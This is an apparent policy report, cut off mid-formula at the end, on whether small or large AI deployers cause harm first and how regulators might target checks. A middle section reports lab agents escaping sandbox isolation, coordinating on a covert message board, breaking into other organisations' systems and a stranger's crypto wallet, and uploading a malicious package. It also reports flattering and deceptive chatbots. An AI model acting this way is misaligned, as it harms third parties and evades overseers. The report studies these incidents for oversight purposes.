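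The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with 5 to 19 employees, a pattern that *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) calls J-shaped. The exact rates are uncertain because only about a tenth of businesses answered the extra questions on AI that the U.S. Census Bureau asked last winter. Between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

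Large firms also led in AI use before chatbots. *AI adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a government survey of 850,000 firms about their technology in 2017, when AI mostly meant machine learning, machine vision and voice recognition. Fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of these, but most firms with more than 5,000 employees did. Within the same industry and state, the largest 1 percent of firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms of below-median size.

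Age had the opposite effect from size. Among firms of similar size in the same industry, the oldest were one or two percentage points less likely to use AI than the young ones. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, also found more use at younger firms. These results give some support to the idea that newcomers adopt AI first, but new firms aren't necessarily small, and in the American data size matters more than age.

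Small firms report lower rates of AI use than large firms, which counts against the simple claim that small firms adopt AI first. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a large firm can answer yes when only one team uses AI. If each employee independently had a 1 percent chance of introducing AI, a firm of four people would have a 4 percent chance of using it, and a firm of 250 would have a 92 percent chance. The real gap is much smaller, so the smallest firms may be quite quick to adopt AI for their size.

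The survey also covers AI of every kind, so a shop that drafts its adverts with a chatbot counts as much as one that clones voices. The most common use is in sales and marketing. The survey leaves out businesses without employees, so it would miss the founders of MorningCall and the programmer who sold DeepNude if they had nobody on the payroll.

### What approval adds

Large firms also seem more likely to buy AI in a form the employer controls. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) studied which public companies had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for big organisations. Companies in the top 5 percent by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to have adopted it. But among adopters, larger firms used it less per employee. The study did not cover start-ups or small private firms.

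Approved use in a large firm may be safer, even though there is more of it, because the employer can decide which data staff may enter, record what they do and make somebody responsible for checking the results. In a two-person firm, the person who wrote the prompt may be the only one available to check the results.

But approval doesn't guarantee that a tool works. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool that Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis themselves.

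The essay uses this case to support a broader argument that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. An earlier collection by the same researchers covered about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables, and none used modern methods such as transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Complex models are hard to test under every condition in which they will be used, and regulators such as the FDA often enforce caution. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because letting them learn by crashing was too dangerous.

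If that is right, incumbents in medicine or criminal justice should be among the last to deploy a risky capability, and others could deploy it first. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 27.6 percent of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in late September 2026, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses. This is weak evidence against the argument, because a clinic that uses AI to write its newsletter counts toward the 27.6 percent even if it doesn't use AI for diagnosis or treatment.

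A more serious gap in the argument is that it only explains why institutions such as hospitals and courts are slow to adopt AI systems. A doctor or lawyer with a chatbot account can use it at work without waiting for the institution to approve it.

### Staff who don't ask

Staff at a cautious employer may still use AI heavily through their own accounts. It is hard to establish how common this is. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of people in a separate survey used generative AI for work. The difference does not measure unapproved use, because the first figure counts firms and the second counts people.

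Large firms are more likely to use AI and employ far more people each, so the share of workers whose firm uses AI is much higher than the share of firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper by a Census team, allows a comparison of the two shares for the winter of 2025–26.

| | Share of firms | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses AI in a business function | 18% | 32% |
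| Workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | 41% |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that in at least 5 percent of firms, which account for at least 9 percent of employment, workers used AI although the firm had not adopted it for any business function. The true figures must be higher, because some firms had adopted AI without their workers using it for tasks. The firms knew about this use and reported it to the government, and the survey cannot detect use that staff hide. These firms also may not have forbidden AI, even though they had not formally adopted it.

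Surveying workers gives a closer estimate of unapproved use. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. It found that 83 percent of workers used chatbots when their employers encouraged it, and 47 percent did when their employers did not. Chatbots suit these occupations, which include teaching and software development, so the rate for all workers would be lower. Many of the 47 percent worked for employers who had no view on chatbot use.

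The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG ran the largest survey on breaking workplace AI rules, questioning more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Nearly half of the employees who used AI at work said they had broken company policy in doing so, for example by putting company information into a public chatbot. More than half said they had presented AI's work as their own. KPMG has an interest in these results because it sells advice on managing AI, but the sample is large, and people rarely admit to breaking rules they haven't broken.

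Surveys from companies that sell products to address unapproved AI use tend to give higher figures. In October 2025, Microsoft, whose Copilot is the approved assistant in many offices, reported that 71 percent of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. That figure includes anyone who had ever tried them, and only 51 percent used them every week.

Surveys also get higher figures when they leave out people who don't use AI. A year earlier, Microsoft and LinkedIn had reported that 78 percent of AI users brought their own tools to work. Since 75 percent of the office workers surveyed used AI, about 59 percent of all those surveyed brought their own tools. The survey is also one of the few to compare firms by size. Among AI users at small and medium-sized companies, 80 percent brought their own tools, almost the same as the overall 78 percent.

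The choice of sample can matter even more, as figures for ordinary adoption show. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. That figure comes from the payments company Ramp and describes businesses in its own transaction data, as Benaich points out in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). Ramp's rate was 55.9 percent, more than twice the Census rate for about the same time, although the Census question also counts free tools. The consultancy McKinsey's figure was nearly nine in ten, but over a third of its respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. We can use the Census to correct such figures for ordinary adoption, but nobody has a similar benchmark for unapproved use.

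Unapproved use is common, and there is no good evidence that it happens mainly at small firms. Even at a bank that bans chatbots, hundreds of employees may be using them on their own. The bank is then deploying chatbots without anyone there having decided to, and its safety staff can't check tools they don't know about.

### Invented citations

Courts provide a much better record of one harm, the use of material fabricated by AI. In June 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers from a small firm for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts around the world had issued 712 decisions involving AI-fabricated material by December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the total had passed 2,000 by November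 2026.

Both counts come from legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers court decisions and does not try to track every fake citation. It therefore omits invented cases that nobody notices.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the size of each firm in 114 American cases from the database that involved lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 had between 2 and 25 lawyers, together making up 90 percent of the total.

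Small practices appear in the database no more often than we would expect from their share of American law firms, and perhaps less often. Above the Law's *Stat of the Week Small Law Is Huge* (2015) gives the share of firms with 20 lawyers or fewer as 95 percent.

But a firm of 1,000 lawyers has far more chances to make a mistake than a lawyer working alone, so it is fairer to count lawyers than firms. The best breakdown, which covers only California, is the State Bar's *Where Do California Attorneys Work?* (2019). It found that 21 percent of the state's lawyers practised alone and 37 percent worked in law firms, and it broke down the second group by firm size. The table uses these figures to calculate each group's share of lawyers in private practice, and leaves out two government offices from Pfefferkorn's count. The size bands do not match exactly, so the last column gives ranges.

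| Size of practice | Firms with invented citations | Private-practice lawyers, California |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 51% | 36% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 40% | 27% to 40% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 9% | 24% to 37% |

Lawyers in practices of up to 25 people were roughly three to six times as likely as those in larger firms to be responsible for one of these cases. The estimate is rough because it compares firms caught across the country with lawyers in one state six years earlier. *Percentage of Solo Lawyers in Private Practice* puts the national share of solo lawyers at 46.9 percent in 1995. If that share still held, solo lawyers would hardly be overrepresented in these cases.

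The best comparison would use the number of documents each group files in court, but nobody seems to have counted those by firm size. Many lawyers in large firms negotiate contracts and seldom file anything. If small-firm lawyers each file three times as many briefs as large-firm lawyers, that difference alone would account for the lower estimate. The court records therefore moderately support the harm-rate claim per lawyer and don't support it per firm. We don't know whether the claim holds per filing.

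People without a lawyer are the most informal users, and Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases with invented citations that involved them, compared with 114 that involved lawyers. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that 16.94 percent of plaintiffs in federal civil cases have represented themselves since generative AI became widespread, up from 11.33 percent before. Self-represented people thus account for 58 percent of the American cases with invented citations but only about 17 percent of federal plaintiffs. The true gap is smaller, because the database also includes state courts, where people more often go without a lawyer, but it is probably still large. These users are the least able to recognise a fake case and often can't afford anyone who would.

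The most likely explanation for the pattern among lawyers is that a large firm has more people to read a brief before it goes to court. Large firms use AI too. Hicks cites a survey in which 80 percent of summer associates, law students hired for the summer mostly by larger firms, used AI at work in 2025, and 96 percent in 2026. Small firms' limited assets make liability less of a threat, but this does not explain the pattern very well, because a lawyer who files invented cases risks a career as well as money. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer for three months.

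Lawyers at large firms also sometimes fail to check AI output. Pfefferkorn's sample of court filings with AI errors includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers each, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan. The Morgan & Morgan lawyer had used the firm's own AI platform, so both the tool and its use were approved. The judge in that case imposed fines in February 2025, 20 months after the widely reported Manhattan decision in Mata v. Avianca.

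That order of events fits the early-warning claim, but it is weak evidence, since about 95 percent of firms are small and one of them was likely to be caught first. The warning was useful because the fault was in how chatbots produce text, which is the same in a firm of any size, and the remedy was to look up the cases.

### A bear with a chatbot in it

AI toys bring together a small maker, a leading laboratory's model and users who cannot judge what they hear. FoloToy, a little-known company, made a toy bear called Kumma that ran by default on GPT-4o, then one of the best-known models. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but FoloToy put the same model into a toy for small children. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access after the consumer group PIRG tested the bear.

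PIRG's testers were adults who talked to each toy as a child might, sometimes at length. Kumma's safeguards weakened as conversations went on. When asked about matches, it explained how to light one. When a tester raised a sexual topic, the bear took it further and introduced new ones. A small maker could evidently do better than FoloToy had, since another small company's toy, Curio's Grok (no relation to xAI's chatbot), usually declined the dangerous questions and suggested finding an adult.

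FoloToy withdrew its toys from sale after the report and announced a safety review. Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month. In January 2026, security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could log in to a website run by Bondu, another small maker of AI toys, and read roughly 50,000 conversations between children and its toys. No test of the model would have found this fault, because it was in the website. Bondu fixed it quickly once the researchers reported it.

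The largest toy companies were slower to use these models. Mattel, which makes Barbie, announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025 but released no product from it that year, and said the first would be for people aged 13 and over. This seems to support the ordering claim well, with the same qualification as companion apps. Small makers were ahead with toys that generate new replies, but Mattel had sold an internet-connected talking doll, Hello Barbie, in 2015. Hello Barbie's replies came from about 8,000 lines that people had written in advance, so it could not have produced new ones as Kumma did.

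PIRG's tests don't show how many children heard anything harmful, and there was no equivalent toy from a large company to compare. But they count somewhat against the early-warning claim, because OpenAI had admitted three months before the report on Kumma that long conversations could weaken ChatGPT's safeguards. The weakness was publicly known in the mainstream product before anyone found it in the bear, and FoloToy could have tested for it by talking to the bear for an afternoon.

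## Large companies as early deployers

The laboratories had advanced hacking skill before anyone else. In 2026, some of their models, including several the public had never had access to, hacked other organisations' computers during tests.

### Break-ins during tests

The most serious known case began inside OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. In July, OpenAI was testing how well this model and others could exploit software flaws. It ran them with reduced safeguards on isolated virtual computers that were not supposed to reach the internet.

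The isolation had already failed during training. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal system for downloading software packages. That system had limited internet access of its own, and by 26 May an agent had found a way to send requests through it. Agents that were meant to work separately were soon using the system as a message board.

Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93 percent of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and in July they looked for answers on other companies' computers. They broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

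An OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, nearly ten weeks after the first note and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI then set up a public page of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. By mid-October the page listed 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on 26 June, a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

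In June, an OpenAI agent also broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

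In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four similar failures, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

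Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 session with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might do real harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes its models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. Its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

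### Do tests count as deployment?

Most of these incidents happened in tests, which a defender of the ordering claim could fairly say are not deployments. Ordinary internal use, such as the coding that Anthropic's staff did with "Model 2", would still count as deployment.

But the objection doesn't help a regulator much, because Hugging Face suffered a real break-in, whatever OpenAI was using the model for at the time. If a capability can cause harm before anyone deploys it, a regulator who waits for the first deployment, whether by a laboratory or a hobbyist, will be late.

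The incidents also complicate the earlier finding that people outside the laboratories were probably the first to use advanced hacking skill without safeguards. Outsiders may have been the first to do so on purpose, but the laboratories had already run their own models with safeguards reduced or removed to measure the models' full abilities.

Early warnings are coming from large companies first, the reverse of what the niche hypothesis predicts. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro already comes close to Mythos 5. Models with similar skills may not be similarly reckless, but a small firm that gives such a model a difficult task and an internet connection could learn a lot from what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic.

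### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also can't show whether a company is monitoring its own agents properly. Outside testers, including staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR, found gaps in internal monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

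Both companies have since let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person team from METR. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, but can require redactions in narrow categories.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know they are taking the conclusions partly on trust.

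OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls, including during internal use. Transluce has a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's alignment tests.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships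 with the assessors.

These complaints matter because an outsider might have learned in May, from internal messages and conversations with staff, that agents were writing to each other. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, which is far more than a six-week pilot provides.

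Anthropic invited METR's staff to work inside the company as evaluators, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates their independence, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Still, the six evaluators have company laptops and can see far more than the public can. No companion-app company has a comparable team working inside it.

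### Consumer products released in a hurry

Meta's chatbots, unlike a laboratory's research models, were available to the public on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set out what the chatbots could acceptably say. The document permitted the chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, although it prohibited more explicit sexual descriptions of children under 13.

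Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages, Meta removed them and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. But its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. This differs from MorningCall, where nobody reads the transcripts.

Reuters also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. A flirtatious Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025, he fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her and died of his injuries. He was much like the customers MorningCall's founders would be phoning, and his chatbot came from one of the largest companies in the world.

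Meta's case counts against the harm-rate claim more than the ordering claim. Meta introduced its first AI characters in September 2023, a year after Character.AI opened to the public, so a newcomer still deployed them first. But the document shows what Meta allowed and not how often its chatbots did it, so we can't use it to determine whether they were more or less dangerous per user than Character.AI's.

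One case at OpenAI had no obvious niche predecessor. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it excessively flattering. The new version praised bad ideas and validated users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the measured results looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch specifically measured flattery.

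ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time. The fault in this update reached the mass market at once, so monitoring small apps would have given no early warning.

The decision rule predicts that companies with large assets and valuable reputations will be more cautious, unless the profit from their bigger audience outweighs the risk. But the rule depends on the company's own estimate of the danger. If a company's tests don't measure flattery, it will estimate the danger from flattery as close to zero, no matter how much it could lose.

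Weak oversight and small size are therefore separate problems, and an inspector who used headcount to decide which companies to trust would have misjudged xAI, Flourish and Descript. xAI, with billions of dollars behind it, let Grok make sexualised images of real people, and Grok scored about as badly as Replika in the simulated crisis conversations. Flourish and Descript are both small, but they were more careful than most of the competitors that researchers tested alongside them.

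State attorneys general have also warned large companies. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies, citing the Reuters report and saying they would hold companies responsible for knowingly harming children. The following month, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT and said its safeguards had not worked.

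California and Delaware had unusual leverage over OpenAI because it was trying to restructure as a more conventional business and their attorneys general oversaw the nonprofit that controlled it. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025 after OpenAI accepted conditions on how it would govern safety. A state lacks this leverage over an app developer in another country, so a large company may be easier to pressure than a small one, even when the small one is behaving worse.

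### What incident databases can show

One way to try to settle who causes more harm is to count the incidents in two large public collections. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts reports from anyone, and its editors record the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news articles and sorts them by features such as industry and type of harm.

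Neither sorts incidents by the size of the deployer, and no published count appears to. A researcher could make one by looking up the size of each company named in the AI Incident Database, as Pfefferkorn did for law firms that filed invented citations. But many entries concern frauds and fake videos whose makers are unidentified. Those makers are often the smallest deployers, and a count of named companies would leave them out.

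The count would also depend heavily on which incidents become public. Suppose large companies cause 100 incidents in a year and half are reported, while small companies cause 1,000 and 2 percent are reported. The database would contain 50 incidents from large companies and 20 from small ones. Large companies would appear to cause 71 percent of incidents, when they actually cause 9 percent.

Journalists and lawyers have good reasons to focus on well-known companies. More readers care about ChatGPT than about an app they have never heard of, and lawyers would rather sue a company that can pay. It is also easier to connect a harm with a well-known product, because a parent who finds ChatGPT on a dead child's phone will recognise it.

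Differences in how much companies disclose add to the bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's higher count more plausibly reflects more publishing than worse behavior by its agents. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

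Catching these incidents takes resources that small firms don't have. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first scan flagged. A two-person company could afford to have a model read its customers' far fewer conversations, but it has to think of doing so, and it has little reason to publish what it finds. Even the laboratories have no clear standards for disclosing such behaviour, as OpenAI conceded after Reuters reported that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki (CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*).

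A regulator that ranked companies by the number of incidents they disclosed would make this problem worse, because the easiest way for a company to improve its rank would be to stop looking for incidents.

### Scale or rate

Defenders of the niche hypothesis can argue that large companies appear so often because they do so much, and some evidence supports them. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The search missed some relevant transcripts, however.

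The same is true of consumer chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people a week, equal to a tenth of Character.AI's monthly audience.

The reply is probably right about the harm-rate claim for companion products, which the simulated conversations also support. It is much less convincing for the break-ins. When Anthropic recreated the situation Mythos 5 had faced, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Incidents were rare in the original runs at least partly because few runs combined a real internet connection with a task the model could not solve in the intended way. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude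 to attack anything, but a security firm or a criminal would tell it to attack.

These figures also can't be compared with a rate for small firms, because no small firm had a model like Mythos 5 in the first half of 2026. Scale doesn't support the claim about order either, because a laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands of tests on the world's most capable models is more likely than anyone else to be the first to see what they do when something goes wrong.

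## How to divide monitoring effort

Government regulators and outside testing groups can examine only a few AI products, so they have to estimate how much harm one more check of each would prevent. Inspecting only the biggest company would miss whatever happens in small apps, and inspecting only the products with the most harm per user would neglect most of the people who get hurt.

Suppose a product has n users, each user has a chance r of suffering a serious event in a given month, and s is the average severity of an event. The expected harm is

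H = n × r × s

A check here means testing a product and getting its owner to fix what the test finds. If e checks prevent a share f(e) of the harm, and each check costs c, then for every dollar spent the next check prevents

H × [f(e + 1) − f(e)] / c

Each check should go to the product with the highest value of this figure at the time. The figure falls as a product receives more checks, because the first checks usually find the most obvious faults. Eventually a different product becomes the better choice.

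### An illustrative month

The numbers in this example are made up. In it, all events are equally serious, all checks take the same effort, and each check prevents a fifth of the harm a product would still cause.

| Product | Users | Serious events per million users | Events in the month | Events the first check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 500 million | 1 | 500 | 100 |
| Companion app | 10 million | 10 | 100 | 20 |
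| One of 300 small apps | about 33,000 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The assistant is by far the highest priority for monitoring, even though it has the lowest rate of harm. Together the small apps cause 200 events, twice as many as the companion app, but a regulator would need 300 checks to test each of them once. Those 300 checks would prevent 40 events, fewer than one check of the assistant would.

The assistant should get the first eight checks. A ninth check of the assistant would prevent about 17 events, while a first check of the companion app would prevent 20, so the companion app should get the next check. After that, the regulator should alternate between the two. It should not test any small app until it has made 53 checks, 30 of the assistant and 23 of the companion app. The harm-rate claim is true in this example, but it is still a poor reason to start with the small apps.

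### What would change the order

The assistant causes 750 times as many events as one small app, so a small app would come first only if its events were more than 750 times as severe, which is hard to imagine. The companion app's events would have to be only five times as severe, which they could easily be if they were mostly suicide attempts and the assistant's were mostly bad financial advice.

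The cost of a check matters in the same way. If a thorough check of the assistant costs $150,000, a small app takes priority when checking it costs less than $200. Software that simulates a user, as in the Singaporean test of companion apps, might bring the cost of testing close to that, but getting an unknown two-person firm to fix the fault could cost far more.

The least realistic assumption is probably that every check prevents a fifth of the remaining harm. A large company may already run most of the tests that a regulator would think of. If an outside check of the assistant prevented only 1 percent of its harm, or five events, the companion app would be the first to check.

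Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, already makes choices like these. It considers how many users a service has and how vulnerable they are, how serious the harm could be, whether the same problems recur, and how the service responds when someone finds a risk, according to its *Making life safer online*. The Online Safety Act probably covers more than 100,000 services, according to Ofcom's *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom (2023), in a page it updated in July 2026, reports investigations into nearly 100 of them, or about one in a thousand.

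Ofcom monitors small services alongside large ones. In 2024 it set up a separate taskforce for risky services that typically reach about 1 percent of the British population or less each month, according to its *Online Safety Bulletin December 2025* (2025). It has also found that informal pressure can sometimes fix a problem faster than a formal investigation, which would reduce the effort each check takes.

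### What better targeting achieved in workplaces

The best evidence on how to target inspections comes from American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee about 8 million of them and can visit fewer than 1 percent. Under a programme from 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed the hazardous-industry workplaces that had reported the highest injury rates two years earlier. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones to inspect.

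*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that random choice to compare inspected workplaces with others that had similarly bad records. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent drop. The benefit to society was about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times its cost to OSHA.

The researchers then estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved if OSHA had chosen workplaces differently. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results.

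| How OSHA could have chosen workplaces | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

The first method needs no machine learning and provides three-quarters of the largest possible gain. It works better than using a single year's record because injuries vary a lot from year to year. A workplace with one terrible year may have fixed the cause before the inspector arrives.

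OSHA had ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 full-time workers. The machine-learning methods ranked them by the expected number of injuries, or by the number an inspection would avert, and both tend to favour large workplaces. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from replacing a rate with a total. The same change moves the assistant to the top of the list in the illustrative month.

In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the same researchers point out that inspections do not necessarily do the most good at the workplaces with the worst records. This is a reason for AI monitors to record what companies change after a check, as well as how badly they did in it. The study provides little evidence about very small firms because the programme covered only workplaces with at least 40 employees.

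### Why complaints are a poor guide

OSHA could rank workplaces because it requires employers to log injuries. Chatbot companies keep no equivalent log, so a regulator may be tempted to count complaints instead.

Even injury logs are unreliable. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that smaller employers are less likely to report injuries. Employers record amputations quite accurately, but are more likely to misreport conditions that develop slowly, such as carpal tunnel syndrome. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that a regulator that relies on injury rates alone will visit many firms that follow the rules, and will miss firms that report inaccurately or have dangerous conditions that haven't yet seriously hurt anyone.

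Complaints about chatbots probably have the same biases. The MorningCall customer who doubled his dose had no reason to complain, because he thought the voice agreed with him. Someone who has slowly come to depend on a companion app may defend it. A company with a complaint button that is easy to find will look worse than one that offers no way to complain. Like incident databases, complaints also over-represent famous companies.

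Companies' own monitoring only partly fills the gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) reports that internal monitoring detected only 24 of 480 publicly known AI incidents, or 5 percent. That figure is probably too low for incidents in general, because problems that companies catch early and fix quietly do not appear in the data.

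Near misses are even harder to learn about. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically record events that almost caused harm, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. If a pharmacist noticed that a MorningCall customer was running out of pills too early and corrected the dose, the pharmacist would have no obvious place to report it.

### Testing a random sample

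A regulator can find faults that nobody has reported by testing randomly chosen apps. This is a form of sentinel monitoring, which means regularly testing a small sample in order to notice a new problem early, rather than to count all of it. If a share p of apps has a fault and the test always detects it, the chance of finding it in at least one of k randomly chosen apps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 10 percent of apps have a fault, a sample of 30 has a 95.8 percent chance of finding it. This figure assumes a very large number of apps. With 300 apps, the chance is 96.4 percent.

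| Apps with the fault | Chance of finding it if the test always works | Chance if the test works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| 5% | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| 1% | 26.0% | 14.0% |

A sample of 30 is therefore good at finding common faults but not rare ones. The last column matters because some faults, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations, may not appear in every test.

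Testing the sample of 30 small apps would directly prevent only four events in the illustrative month. But moving checks from the large products to the sample would also sacrifice little direct prevention, because checks have diminishing returns. Suppose the regulator can make 60 checks a month. To prevent the most harm directly, it would make 30 checks of the assistant, 23 of the companion app and seven of small apps. If it instead used 30 checks on the two large products and 30 on a random sample of small apps, it would directly prevent about 12 fewer events a month. The sample is worth having if its warnings prevent more than 12 events a month on average.

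Random checks also help a regulator find out whether its checks work. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that many inspections follow an accident or complaint, so the inspected workplaces may differ from the rest in ways that researchers can't fully correct for. Johnson and colleagues could measure the effect of inspections only because OSHA had chosen some workplaces at random.

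### How much a warning is worth

The value of a warning depends on how far ahead it comes. Suppose a fault now present in small apps would cause h events a month if it reached the assistant. It would get there L months after the warning, and the assistant's developer needs F months to fix it. Let q be the chance that the fault really would spread and that the developer acts on the warning. The expected number of events prevented is then

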